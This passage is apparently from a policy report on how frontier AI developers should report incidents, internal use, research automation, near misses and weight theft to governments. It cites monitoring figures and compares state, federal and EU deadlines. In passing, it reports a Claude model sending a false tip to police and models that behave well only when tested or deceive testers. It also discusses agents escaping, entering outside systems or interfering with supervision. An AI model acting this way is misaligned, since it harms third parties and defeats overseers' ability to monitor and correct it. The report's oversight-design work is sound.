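For the last answer, the developer should report the number of changes and reviewers along with the percentage of changes reviewed. Suppose engineers make 2,000 changes a month and experts review 90 percent of them. A year later, AI agents make most of 20,000 monthly changes and experts review half. The experts now check 10,000 changes instead of 1,800, but the number that no expert checks has risen from 200 to 10,000. If the company has the same number of experts, each also has less than a fifth of the time for each review.

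Machines already do much of this checking at Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's data, an automatic monitor blocked over 20,000 agent actions in August 2026, about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. Officials should know that this is only about one flagged transcript in 2,000, though it may be a sensible use of reviewers' time.

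### A risk report built as an argument

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, published the guide by Delaney and colleagues in April 2026. The developer would argue that its internal use is acceptably safe and give the evidence, rather than answer a list of questions. It would deal separately with the danger that a model misbehaves on its own initiative and the danger that an employee misuses, steals or tampers with one. For each, it would consider means, motive and opportunity.

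For a misbehaving model, evidence about means includes tests of how well it can hack and hide its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes tests in which the model seems to have an unwatched chance to act against the company. Its permissions and the systems that monitor it determine its opportunity. For an employee, the developer would report how much more the internal model could help with an attack than public tools could, how the company vets staff, and how many people have each level of access. The guide would put the part about employees in a separate confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use it to plan an attack.

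The structure also shows which safety arguments are likely to fail first. The argument that a model is too weak to do harm will stop holding as the model improves. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about the model's motives to matter most in the long run, but these are also the hardest to support, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

The developer would update its argument within 14 days whenever any of the three factors becomes materially worse. Suppose a developer connects an unreleased model to the computers that train its successor. The model now has more opportunity to do harm, so a new report is due even though its weights and test scores haven't changed. A quarterly report would cover small changes that add up.

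The weakness is that the developer decides whether its own argument still holds. The guide partly addresses this by asking for the strongest counterarguments and an explanation of any missing evidence. A drafter could also name changes that would always require an update, such as a model's first access to training systems or to the weights of other models.

### What a quarterly summary can leave out

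California already requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule." New York's law imposes a similar duty. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would apply the same interval nationally, with the improvement that a developer would need the Under Secretary of Commerce's agreement to use a different schedule.

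These summaries can omit a lot. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer might comply by writing that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk low. It would not have to name the models, say when staff began using them, list the tasks the models performed or mention a less serious incident. It could also leave out how much AI had sped up its research, because faster research isn't an incident.

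The bill's ban on knowingly giving a false impression doesn't apply to these summaries either, because it covers only the reports that developers publish with a new model. Drafters should extend it to confidential reports, which outsiders can't correct.

Other parts of the bill would help. Very large developers would have to give licensed outside assessors unredacted access, and the assessments would cover internal use. The Under Secretary could set the format of the quarterly summaries by regulation, and so require the answers that Charnock and colleagues prioritize. But the bill would not require such a regulation, so listing the minimum contents in the statute would be safer.

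California already requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally," and the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. A developer could notify the agency within 14 days of deciding to do so, or of giving a model privileged work if that came first. The notice need only identify the model, its main uses and any abilities that go materially beyond those of the company's public models. The full assessment could follow in the next quarterly report.

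### The word "unprompted"

Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act makes faster AI research reportable in itself. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, also in the House of Representatives, would require a developer to report evidence that a covered model, "when unprompted," had shown the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. The duty would apply only if the developer knew or reasonably believed that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

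Almost everything an AI agent does begins with a prompt. If a researcher tells an agent to make a training program run faster and the agent works alone for a week, the researcher has still prompted it. On a literal reading, the clause would exclude this and nearly every other use of AI in research today.

On a second reading, the research clause covers cases where nobody asked the model for AI research in particular. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to tidy a database, and it might start redesigning its own training instead. This would be alarming, but if the agent got around any limits, the bill's clause on evading human control would probably already cover it, and the research clause would add little.

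"Unprompted" could also mean that the model worked without further help after receiving a goal. This reading makes the most sense if the clause is meant as an early warning, since research that needs no human steering can grow as fast as a company can buy chips. But the word is hard to read that way. The bill's cyber and weapons clauses contain no such condition, so a court would assume that the sponsors meant "unprompted" to exclude something, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could reasonably say that it excludes ordinary use by researchers.

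The sponsors may have wanted to avoid requiring a report from every company whose engineers use a coding assistant. That concern is fair, but it would be better to limit the reporting duty by how much AI accelerates research than by who started the task. A drafter should delete "when unprompted" and require a report only when AI's contribution to research reaches a stated level. This requires a way to measure that contribution.

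### Measures of research automation

#### The share of work that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate alongside measures of how well the company oversees agents and how it divides its computing power.

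According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

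Claude is therefore grading Claude, and any bias in its judgment would affect the result. The share is also a poor measure of value. AI could lead 26 small tasks out of 100 while people made the few decisions that determined whether the next model was good.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, calls such fractions relatively useless because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people do 100 tasks a month, and AI agents then add 50 routine checks that weren't worth anyone's time before. AI now leads a third of the work, although people still do all the original tasks.

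#### The success rate on assigned tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This is a success rate, not a share of all research, so it does not show that OpenAI has automated more than Anthropic. If researchers assign a tenth of their work to agents and the agents complete about half of it, agents are doing only about 5 percent of the research.

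The average success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, an average of 46 percent would mean that about 39 percent of the tasks were checks. If researchers raised that share to 60 percent, the average would rise to 57 percent without any improvement in the agents. Conversely, researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work, which could hold the success rate steady while automation grows quickly. A report should give the number of tasks and the success rate for each kind of task.

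#### Agent time and computing

OpenAI's September post of the same name (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A night of agent work raises the figure by the same amount whether it leads to a discovery or to nothing.

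Wasted computing is more likely to be noticed, because researchers compete for it. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing goes to experiments designed and coded by people with how much goes to those designed and coded by AI. A company that lets AI use a large part of its computing evidently trusts the AI's judgment. But one huge training run can make the AI share look small even when AI runs most of the experiments. If people plan a run that takes 900 units of computing while AI runs 10,000 small experiments on another 100, the AI share is only 10 percent. The comparison also requires a rule for who "designed" an experiment that an agent suggested and a researcher edited.

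Totals can also hide shifts in computing between models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, computing for a set of experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing. An official who saw only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction, so developers should report computing by class of model.

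*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures, including how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labor. It would be harder to distort all of these measures at once, though higher chip prices would also raise capital's share.

#### The overall pace of progress

Officials most want to know how much faster models are improving, which is also the hardest thing to measure. METR spent August to October 2026 examining the question inside Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, which implies that AI alone would have raised the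 pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The two estimates are roughly consistent, although they use different baselines.

Figures on staff productivity can't substitute for such an estimate. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average, but estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that improvement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. An official given only the fourfold figure could not tell whether the pace of progress had barely changed or nearly doubled.

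#### From measures to a trigger

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would lead to limits. A reporting duty doesn't have to settle that, because a report is much cheaper than a restriction. The duty could read:

> A developer must notify the agency when AI systems first carry out a major category of its AI research without human help, whether or not a person instructs them. It must also notify the agency when the share of that research led by AI has risen by ten percentage points since its last notice.

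On Anthropic's figures, this would have produced two notices between February and August. The developer would have to use the same method each time or recalculate the old figure with the new method. The agency could build a common method from existing work, since Anthropic took its automation scale from Epoch AI and OpenAI uses Epoch's list of research tasks to sort its agents' work. The other measures belong in the quarterly report, where officials can check whether they show the same trend.

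### Are these figures too valuable to share?

Companies will object that such figures are among their most valuable secrets, and METR's experience gives them some support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If so, a leak from a government file could also help those developers, and a foreign spy could learn which company's work was most worth stealing.

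But METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and these are most of what a government needs for planning. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish the 26 and 46 percent figures, so they evidently don't consider the headline numbers too valuable to share. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward AI that can improve itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

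The objection applies more strongly to the evidence behind the numbers. Officials still need some of it, because both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it, and a bare figure like "twice as fast" would hide their doubts. The developer could send the agency its estimates, the range of uncertainty and the method, and let a few government specialists read the underlying data at the company's offices. It would not need to send the details of successful experiments, which would help a rival far more than a government planner.

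Developers should send their computing figures only to the government, even if they publish everything else they report. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly reveals a large shift of computing toward internal research, its competitors may feel compelled to make the same shift.

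## Setting thresholds, deadlines and the content of a report

Officials need to hear quickly about an intruder copying model weights, because the intruder may be gone tomorrow. An estimate of how much research is led by AI will be almost as useful in two weeks. A single deadline for both would be too late for the theft or needlessly early for the estimate.

### When to use each kind of report

An event report suits an incident that happens at a particular time and whose effects officials may still be able to limit. If a theft is equally likely on any day of a 90-day reporting cycle, officials would wait an average of 45 days for the next due date.

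Periodic reports suit figures that officials need to compare over time, such as test scores and counts of minor incidents. They also help officials interpret a lack of event reports. When a developer sends none for a year, officials can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody noticed, or someone decided not to report. A quarterly form can require a named executive to state that the company knows of no unreported incident, which makes it riskier to withhold a report deliberately.

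A change notice corrects an earlier report that has become misleading. A drafter who is unsure whether a change needs one can ask whether an official relying on the last report would now make a mistake. An official could do so if the report listed copies of the weights in two countries and the company has since sent a copy to a third, but not if the company has only moved a copy between two equally secure rooms.

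One office can handle different kinds of reports. California's Office of Emergency Services takes both incident reports and periodic summaries about internal use through the same channel, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

### The deadlines compared

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, according to the text CounselStack reproduces. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats gave the same figure when they announced the signed law. Illinois's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to BillTrack50, the same day as New York's. The EU deadlines below come from Kodama and Chen, and the two federal bills are described as introduced in the House of Representatives.

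| Instrument | First report | Urgent cases | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Amendments optional; internal-use summaries every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Same as California | Same as California |
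| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No separate deadline listed | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | No separate deadline listed | Same |
| EU Code: death of a person | 10 days | No separate deadline listed | Same |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | No separate deadline listed | Same |
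| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 24 hours after discovery, to law enforcement | Amendments "as necessary"; internal-use summaries every three months |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days after knowledge or reasonable belief, or sooner if Commerce decides | Faster, on a timetable that Commerce would set; Commerce then has 48 hours to tell congressional leaders | Required as material information becomes available |

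The difference between a three-day and a seven-day reporting deadline could matter after a theft. Suppose an intruder breaks into one developer and moves on to a second five days after the first discovers the theft. A report after 72 hours would give officials two days to warn the second developer, while a report after seven or 15 days would come too late.

#### When the clock starts

When a deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. Governor Hochul's proposal for New York copied California's 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators then negotiated a 72-hour deadline and made a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred enough to require a report, as City & State New York (2025) reported. If a developer saw signs of a theft on the first of the month and confirmed it ten days later, it would have to report by the fourth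 in New York. In California, if "discovering" means confirming, it could wait until the 26th.

New York's wording is ambiguous, though, because it gives developers 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from a reasonable belief without stating which governs. Legislators presumably meant whichever comes first, but a company could argue that it may use the later date. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by mentioning only reasonable belief.

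#### Urgent cases

The 24-hour deadlines apply only to an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They wouldn't cover an intruder who is still copying weights or an agent still active in a bank's network. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is better because it would speed up reports of any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm," although it leaves Commerce to set the number of hours.

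The FRONTIER Act requires developers to send urgent reports to a law enforcement agency and ordinary ones to the Under Secretary of Commerce. The 72-hour duty to file an ordinary report applies "except as provided in" the urgent clause, so a developer that had reported an incident to law enforcement could argue that it owed the Under Secretary nothing. The office set up to understand such incidents might then receive no report of the worst ones. The bill should require both reports for urgent incidents.

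The bill also sets a deadline for the licensed outside bodies that assess very large developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, which is a long time to allow for an imminent risk.

The deadline for telling Congress in Moran's bill also needs correcting. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about urgent reports and 30 days for "any report submitted under paragraph (2)." In that subsection, paragraph (2) covers supplemental reports, so the bill, read literally, sets no deadline for telling Congress about an ordinary first report. The sponsor probably meant the other paragraph (2), which lists reportable activity.

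#### Deadlines by type of harm

The EU Code sets its shortest deadline for damage that can spread, such as a failure of the power grid. It may allow more time for a death because it is hard to connect one to a model. But a developer can't know its deadline until it knows what kind of harm occurred. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network might have disrupted critical infrastructure, committed a serious breach and contributed to a death. The safest rule is to follow the shortest deadline that might apply until the facts are clear.

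#### Meeting state and federal deadlines with one report

All three state laws would let a developer comply by following a designated federal rule, if that rule's reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A federal drafter who wants one report to satisfy every government should choose a deadline of 72 hours or less, which could meet that test in all three states. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's three, so a developer might have to report to New York first and to the federal government four days later. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include equivalent outside audits, which Moran's bill lacks.

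### How much a model can improve before a report arrives

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. After t months, the length has grown by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

At this rate it grows about 2 percent in 72 hours, 5 percent in a week and 10 percent in 15 days. It grows 78 percent in a quarter and tenfold in a year.

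These figures measure general ability, mostly at software tasks, and not danger. A model that can handle 5 percent longer tasks may be no more dangerous than the one before it, or it may be able to do something that no earlier model could. Anthropic's Firefox test showed how sudden such a jump can be.

The estimate is still a useful guide for periodic reports. A yearly report would be badly out of date long before the next one. A quarterly report is barely tolerable, because ability nearly doubles between reports. If the doubling time fell to two months, ability would grow 2.8-fold in a quarter, so the agency should be able to shorten the interval without waiting for a new law.

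The estimate is of little use in deciding how fast a developer should report an incident. A week's delay in reporting a theft is harmful even if no model has improved in the meantime, because it gives the thief a week's head start.

### Three dates in the Philadelphia case

In July 2026 a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

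Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip. Suppose the model sent it on July 15, Anthropic found it on September 25, and the police heard about it on October 2. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and the police heard seven days later. If the tip had been reportable, Anthropic would have met a seven-day deadline running from discovery, even though the police heard 79 days after the model sent it.

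A deadline that runs from discovery rewards slow detection. Suppose two developers both report within 72 hours of finding an incident. One checks its agents' logs every day, so it reports about four days after the event. The other checks every 90 days, so it reports an average of 48 days after the event. Both comply, but the first spends more on monitoring and probably files more reports, because some evidence will have disappeared by the time the second checks its logs. Readers who judge safety by the number of reports will therefore think the first developer is more dangerous.

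A deadline that ran from the event would be unfair, since nobody can report what they don't know. Starting it when a company has reasonable grounds to believe the event has happened helps with companies that have the evidence but avoid drawing the conclusion, though not with those that never look for evidence.

Drafters can weaken a company's incentive not to look for problems in several ways. The law can set a maximum time for reviewing logs, perhaps seven days for agents that can reach the live internet. It can also define when a company "learns" something, which should include when an employee sees the evidence, even if no lawyer has. Not every automatic alert should count, because monitoring systems like Anthropic's flag far more transcripts than people can read. But for the most serious class of alerts, the reporting deadline could start running two days after the system raises the alert,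 whether or not anyone has opened it.

Every report should also give the dates when the event happened, when the company detected it and when it told the people affected. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act ask for the date of the incident but not the date of its discovery. Moran's bill asks for the date of discovery but doesn't expressly ask when the event happened. With both dates, an agency could see how long each developer takes to notice a problem.

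Hoefer reports that in October the White House task force told companies to disclose incidents "immediately" but did not say when the deadline starts to run. Without a starting point, the instruction would not have changed the 72 days in the example.

### Narrow and precise, or broad and light

The Frontier Model Forum argues for narrow definitions with concrete thresholds or categories of harm, written with advice from the companies that must report. It warns that broad definitions would hide serious incidents among many trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, making their reports impossible to compare. It also wants deadlines that allow for thorough analysis, because a company that has to explain an incident too early will send unreliable information.

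Arnold and Llerena have the opposite worry, that officials will never hear about most incidents. They would make many more kinds of event reportable but keep the reporting requirements light, limiting more demanding disclosures to narrow categories. They would require rapid reports for a small group of severe incidents and accept slower ones for many others, possibly including the Hugging Face breach.

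The two positions are closer than they appear, because a definition can be broad without being vague. "Any agent that enters an outside system without permission" is broad, but an engineer can apply it by reading a log. "Serious loss of control" covers fewer events but is much vaguer.

They also nearly agree on timing. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers send a simple notice first and a thorough report after the event is over, if reporting fully right away would interfere with fixing the problem. That answers the Forum's complaint about premature analysis, as long as the first notice doesn't have to give the cause. Moran's bill is inconsistent on this. One clause requires a "detailed description" within seven days, while another lets the developer report whatever it knows at the time. Developers should be allowed to answer "not yet known" in a first notice.

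The remaining dispute is over who decides which incidents deserve attention. Under a narrow rule, a developer might judge that ten incidents a year qualify and spend 100 hours reporting each, or 1,000 hours in total. Under a broad rule, it might send 300 one-page notices that take an hour each, and officials might ask for full reports on ten of them, for a total of 1,300 hours. The broad rule takes 30 percent more time, but it lets officials choose which ten incidents get a full report. Officials can also see whether another company recently had the same problem, which the developer can't.

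This makes the broad rule better for first notices, as long as someone reads them. At half an hour each, 300 notices a year would take 150 hours, which is manageable for one developer. If the number rose to 30,000, the Forum would be right, and most notices should go in a quarterly count.

Developers should have to file full reports in fewer cases than one-page notices. A notice takes little work, but a full report requires an investigation that can occupy the engineers who are trying to repair the system. Officials should have to request a full report, except for thefts, control incidents and dangerous capabilities, where it should be automatic.

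Making updates automatic matters because the state laws provide only that a developer "may" amend its first report. A company could write that it doesn't know how an agent escaped, find out a week later and never tell the state.

### Near misses

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine U.S. industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They identify two stages before a near miss. A hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when the flawed system interacts with the outside world. For example, a badly configured test environment is a hazard, and running an agent in it creates a situation. It is a near miss if the agent reaches a stranger's server and happens to stop there, and a harm event if the agent breaks in and does damage.

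Near misses are worth reporting because there are more of them. Suppose three safeguards stand between an agent and an outside system, and each fails independently one time in ten. All three fail once in 1,000 attempts. Exactly two fail in 27 attempts out of 1,000, since

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027

In a year with 200 attempts, officials could expect about five near misses of this kind, but the chance of an escape would be only one in five. If they waited for an escape, they would probably learn nothing that year. The near misses could also show that the same two safeguards tend to fail together, which would mean the real chance of an escape is higher than one in 1,000 per attempt.

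#### Moran's clause and the federal guidance

Moran's near-miss clause covers serious, reasonably likely harm that only luck prevented. Its examples of luck are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of ability or intent, and "other fortuity." The developer must report if an agent uploads a malicious package and the software repository's scanner rejects it, but not if the developer's own gateway blocks the upload.

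The word "only" narrows the clause a lot. In the example with three safeguards, none of the 27 near misses would be reported, because the last safeguard worked. A company could rely on that safeguard for months without telling anyone that the other two were failing. It would also have to determine within seven days why a harm did not occur, which is often harder than finding out why one did.

Another problem is that the clause applies to any "incident or harm" of the types in the bill's five main categories. Two of those categories describe dangerous capabilities, and a third describes evidence that AI can automate research. It is hard to say what it would mean for luck to prevent a capability. The clause would be clearer if it covered only thefts and control incidents.

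The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA defines a control near miss more broadly, as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. This definition would cover a case in which only the last safeguard held. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance sets up channels for reporting such events to the three agencies. But the guidance is voluntary, so companies don't have to report them.

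#### Compulsory or voluntary?

The Frontier Model Forum would keep reporting of near misses voluntary. According to Hoefer, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting regimes to cover near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Wei and Heim explain why doing both is difficult. Learning from reports requires people to admit mistakes that a system meant for accountability would punish. They found that few systems serve both purposes, and suggest that a government may need separate ones.

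Aviation gives some support for separate reporting channels. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated the agency's reporting systems captured 91 percent of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Most reports came through one central system. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the total and added details to another 7 percent that others had already reported. An AI developer's contractors and cloud provider might add details in the same way.

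But an AI agent that nearly escaped is more embarrassing than a bird strike, and the handful of AI developers compete far more directly than thousands of pilots do. If reporting were purely voluntary, companies would probably favor near misses that make their safeguards look good.

A reasonable compromise is to require a short notice when only luck or one remaining safeguard prevented a theft or a control incident. Developers would give the number of less serious near misses in the quarterly report, and anyone could describe others through a voluntary channel. A company with only one safeguard would have to report every time that safeguard worked, which would give it a good reason to install a second. The government should penalize developers for hiding a near miss but not for having one.

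### A specimen schedule

The schedule below sets a 72-hour deadline for events in which someone may still be able to limit the damage. A developer that finds a theft at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have until 6 p.m. on Monday to report it. Meeting this deadline would be uncomfortable but possible if the first notice fits on one page. That notice would list the model, the kind of event, the three dates, whether the event is continuing, and a person whom officials can call at any hour.

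The full report would follow within 30 days. If the matter is still open, the developer would send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, as under the EU Code. Much of a report on a control incident would answer Arnold and Llerena's questions about how difficult it was to stop the agent, how the model differed from public versions, what remains uncertain, and when and with what safeguards testing will resume. Following the federal guidance, the report would also include an analysis of the root cause, which depends on logs that nobody can alter without detection.

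The deadlines are judgment calls, and the agency should be able to adjust them. For example, if developers had to correct half of their first notices, they would be required to give too much information too early.

| Item | Trigger | First notice | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Reasonable belief that someone has copied or altered nonpublic weights without permission, or had a credible chance of doing so | 72 hours, or 24 if it is continuing: how much was taken, and whether the intruder still has access | 30 days: route in, suspected culprit, repairs |
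| Weaker protection or new custody | A copy goes to a new organization or country, the shortest copying time halves, or a major protection is off for more than a day | 14 days before a planned change, or 72 hours after an unexpected one: what changed and how serious it is | Next quarterly report: new description and compensating measures |
| Publication of weights | Decision to let anyone download them | 30 days before release: version and planned date | At release: test results for that version |
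| Copying through outputs | A large coordinated campaign, using false identities or evading limits, against a model with a reported dangerous capability | 30 days: scale and suspected operator | Next quarterly report: smaller campaigns and countermeasures |
| Dangerous capability or finding | Reason to believe that it could materially help a serious attack, beyond earlier reports and the baseline tools | 7 days, or 24 hours if an attack is imminent or under way: target, severity, and who has access | 30 days, by a more secure channel: method, tests and safeguards |
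| Control incident | Without the operator intending it, an agent enters or alters an outside system without permission, submits false information to a public authority, tries to copy weights, or interferes with supervision | 72 hours, or 24 if the agent is still active: systems affected, and whether their owners know | 30 days: instructions, test conditions, cause, similar earlier events, and terms for restarting |
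| Near miss | Only luck or one remaining safeguard prevented a theft or control incident | 30 days: what failed and what prevented the harm | Next quarterly report: counts and patterns |
| Internal use | Decision to use a model extensively inside the company, or its first privileged work | 14 days: main uses, and abilities beyond those of public models | Next quarterly report: safety argument and share of work that people review |
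| Research automation | AI first does a major category of research without human help, or its share of research rises by ten percentage points | 14 days after the company measures it: new figure and method | Next quarterly report: other measures and range of uncertainty |
| Evaluation results | End of each quarter, and each release | At release: last version tested and changes since | Quarterly: results for each task, test conditions, and dangers not tested |

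## Receiving, protecting and checking the reports

A company's lawyers will want to know who will read a report before they let an engineer describe a failed safeguard in it. A rule can require a lot of detail if the agency receiving the reports keeps them confidential and uses them fairly. Otherwise, companies will write as little as the law allows, and officials will need a way to learn what the companies omitted.

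### Choosing the recipient

Kolt and colleagues propose four tests for a government body that receives reports. It should be able to protect and understand sensitive information, have enough staff and legal authority to respond, and act impartially. The table applies these tests to the main candidates, using rough judgments based on each body's usual work.

| Recipient | Expertise | Security | Power to act | Impartiality |
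|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Used to trade secrets, but would need stronger systems for the most sensitive reports | Export controls today; subpoenas or emergency orders under the House bills | Promotes the industry it would oversee |
| Intelligence and cyber defense agencies | Strong on theft and cyberattacks | Best, since they already guard classified files | Can pursue intruders and warn targets, but have little authority over developers | Some also buy AI models |
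| California Office of Emergency Services | Mostly disasters, plus a cybersecurity center | Probably weak against a foreign intelligence service | Can alert responders; only the attorney general can seek fines | Has little stake in federal disputes |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Mostly banks and insurers | Used to financial secrets | State enforcement only | Has little stake in federal disputes |
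| EU AI Office | AI specialists, with a scientific panel | Outside U.S. control | Can evaluate models, and the Commission can enforce the AI Act | Oversees mainly foreign companies |

California sends these reports to Cal OES, its emergency services office, which mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. The office also takes reports of hazardous spills, so it knows how to receive urgent news and pass it on, but judging whether an agent's strange behavior points to a wider danger takes a different skill. It also can't punish a company that hides something. That power belongs to the attorney general, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, so the people who read the reports have to persuade the attorney general to act on them.

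New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This gives it one clear advantage over California, because regulators can't notice a missing report from a company they don't know about. California has no such register and assumes that regulators will work out which companies the law covers, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

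Kolt and colleagues suggest that different agencies might receive different kinds of report, with cyber findings going to a cyber agency and biological ones to biosecurity specialists. But an engineer who has just found an intruder shouldn't have to choose among five agencies. Developers could send every report to a single address at Commerce, where staff would forward it to the right specialists within hours. Commerce is a compromise candidate because it has the technical staff and would have the legal powers, but would need help from the intelligence agencies to keep the files safe.

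### Moving reports between governments

Some state laws limit how reports can be shared, which could keep a warning from the officials who need it. Suppose a quarterly summary filed in Illinois shows that an unreleased model has begun to deceive its testers, but not in a way that counts as an incident. Arnold and Llerena would have the state share such a summary with federal officials and with its own governor and legislature.

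Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives, would let Commerce share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement. The same limits on use would bind those agencies. But the bill takes its definition of "agency" from a statute that covers only federal bodies, and it gives Commerce no express power to send a report to California or Britain.

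Congress isn't an agency under that definition either. Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders about certain reports, and the clause that extends the bill's protections to recipients doesn't clearly cover those leaders. A committee chair could describe a company's security failure at a public hearing. The bill should let Commerce give the leaders the most sensitive details in a classified briefing.

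European officials may soon have information that would help American officials. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. Strict U.S. secrecy rules would make sharing more likely, since the Commission is unlikely to send a company's secrets to a government that might have to publish them. A U.S. law could also let Commerce urgently warn allies about how an intruder works without naming the victim company.

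### What Moran's bill protects

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. Moran's bill would exempt the reports from that act and from state and local disclosure laws. Under the bill, filing a report also wouldn't waive trade secret protection or attorney-client privilege. Without that provision, a rival might argue in court that a method stopped being secret when its owner gave it to the government.

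The bill would ban using a report to regulate or penalize the company that filed it. In addition, nobody could use the report as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or obtain it through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. The protection would also cover drafts and messages that the company created solely to prepare the report, but not server logs, which would exist anyway.

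There are two exceptions besides the one for national security risks. Commerce could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, and anyone could still hold the company liable using information "obtained independently of the report."

#### Candor against accountability

Keeping the reports out of court makes honest explanations safer. An engineer might write, "We switched off the alarm in March because it slowed training, and nobody switched it back on." That may be the most useful sentence in the report, because other developers could then check their own alarms. If a court could read it, the company's lawyers would probably replace it with something like "a monitoring control was temporarily unavailable."

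This protection makes it harder to hold developers accountable. A hospital that lost its records to a runaway agent couldn't use the developer's own account in a lawsuit. It could demand the developer's logs, but might not know which ones to ask for. If an attorney general learned about a theft from a report and then obtained the company's access logs by subpoena, the company could argue that the logs weren't independent of the report, because nobody would have looked for them without it. The bill doesn't settle this. A developer that expected an investigation might report everything it could think of, hoping to keep the facts from being used against it.

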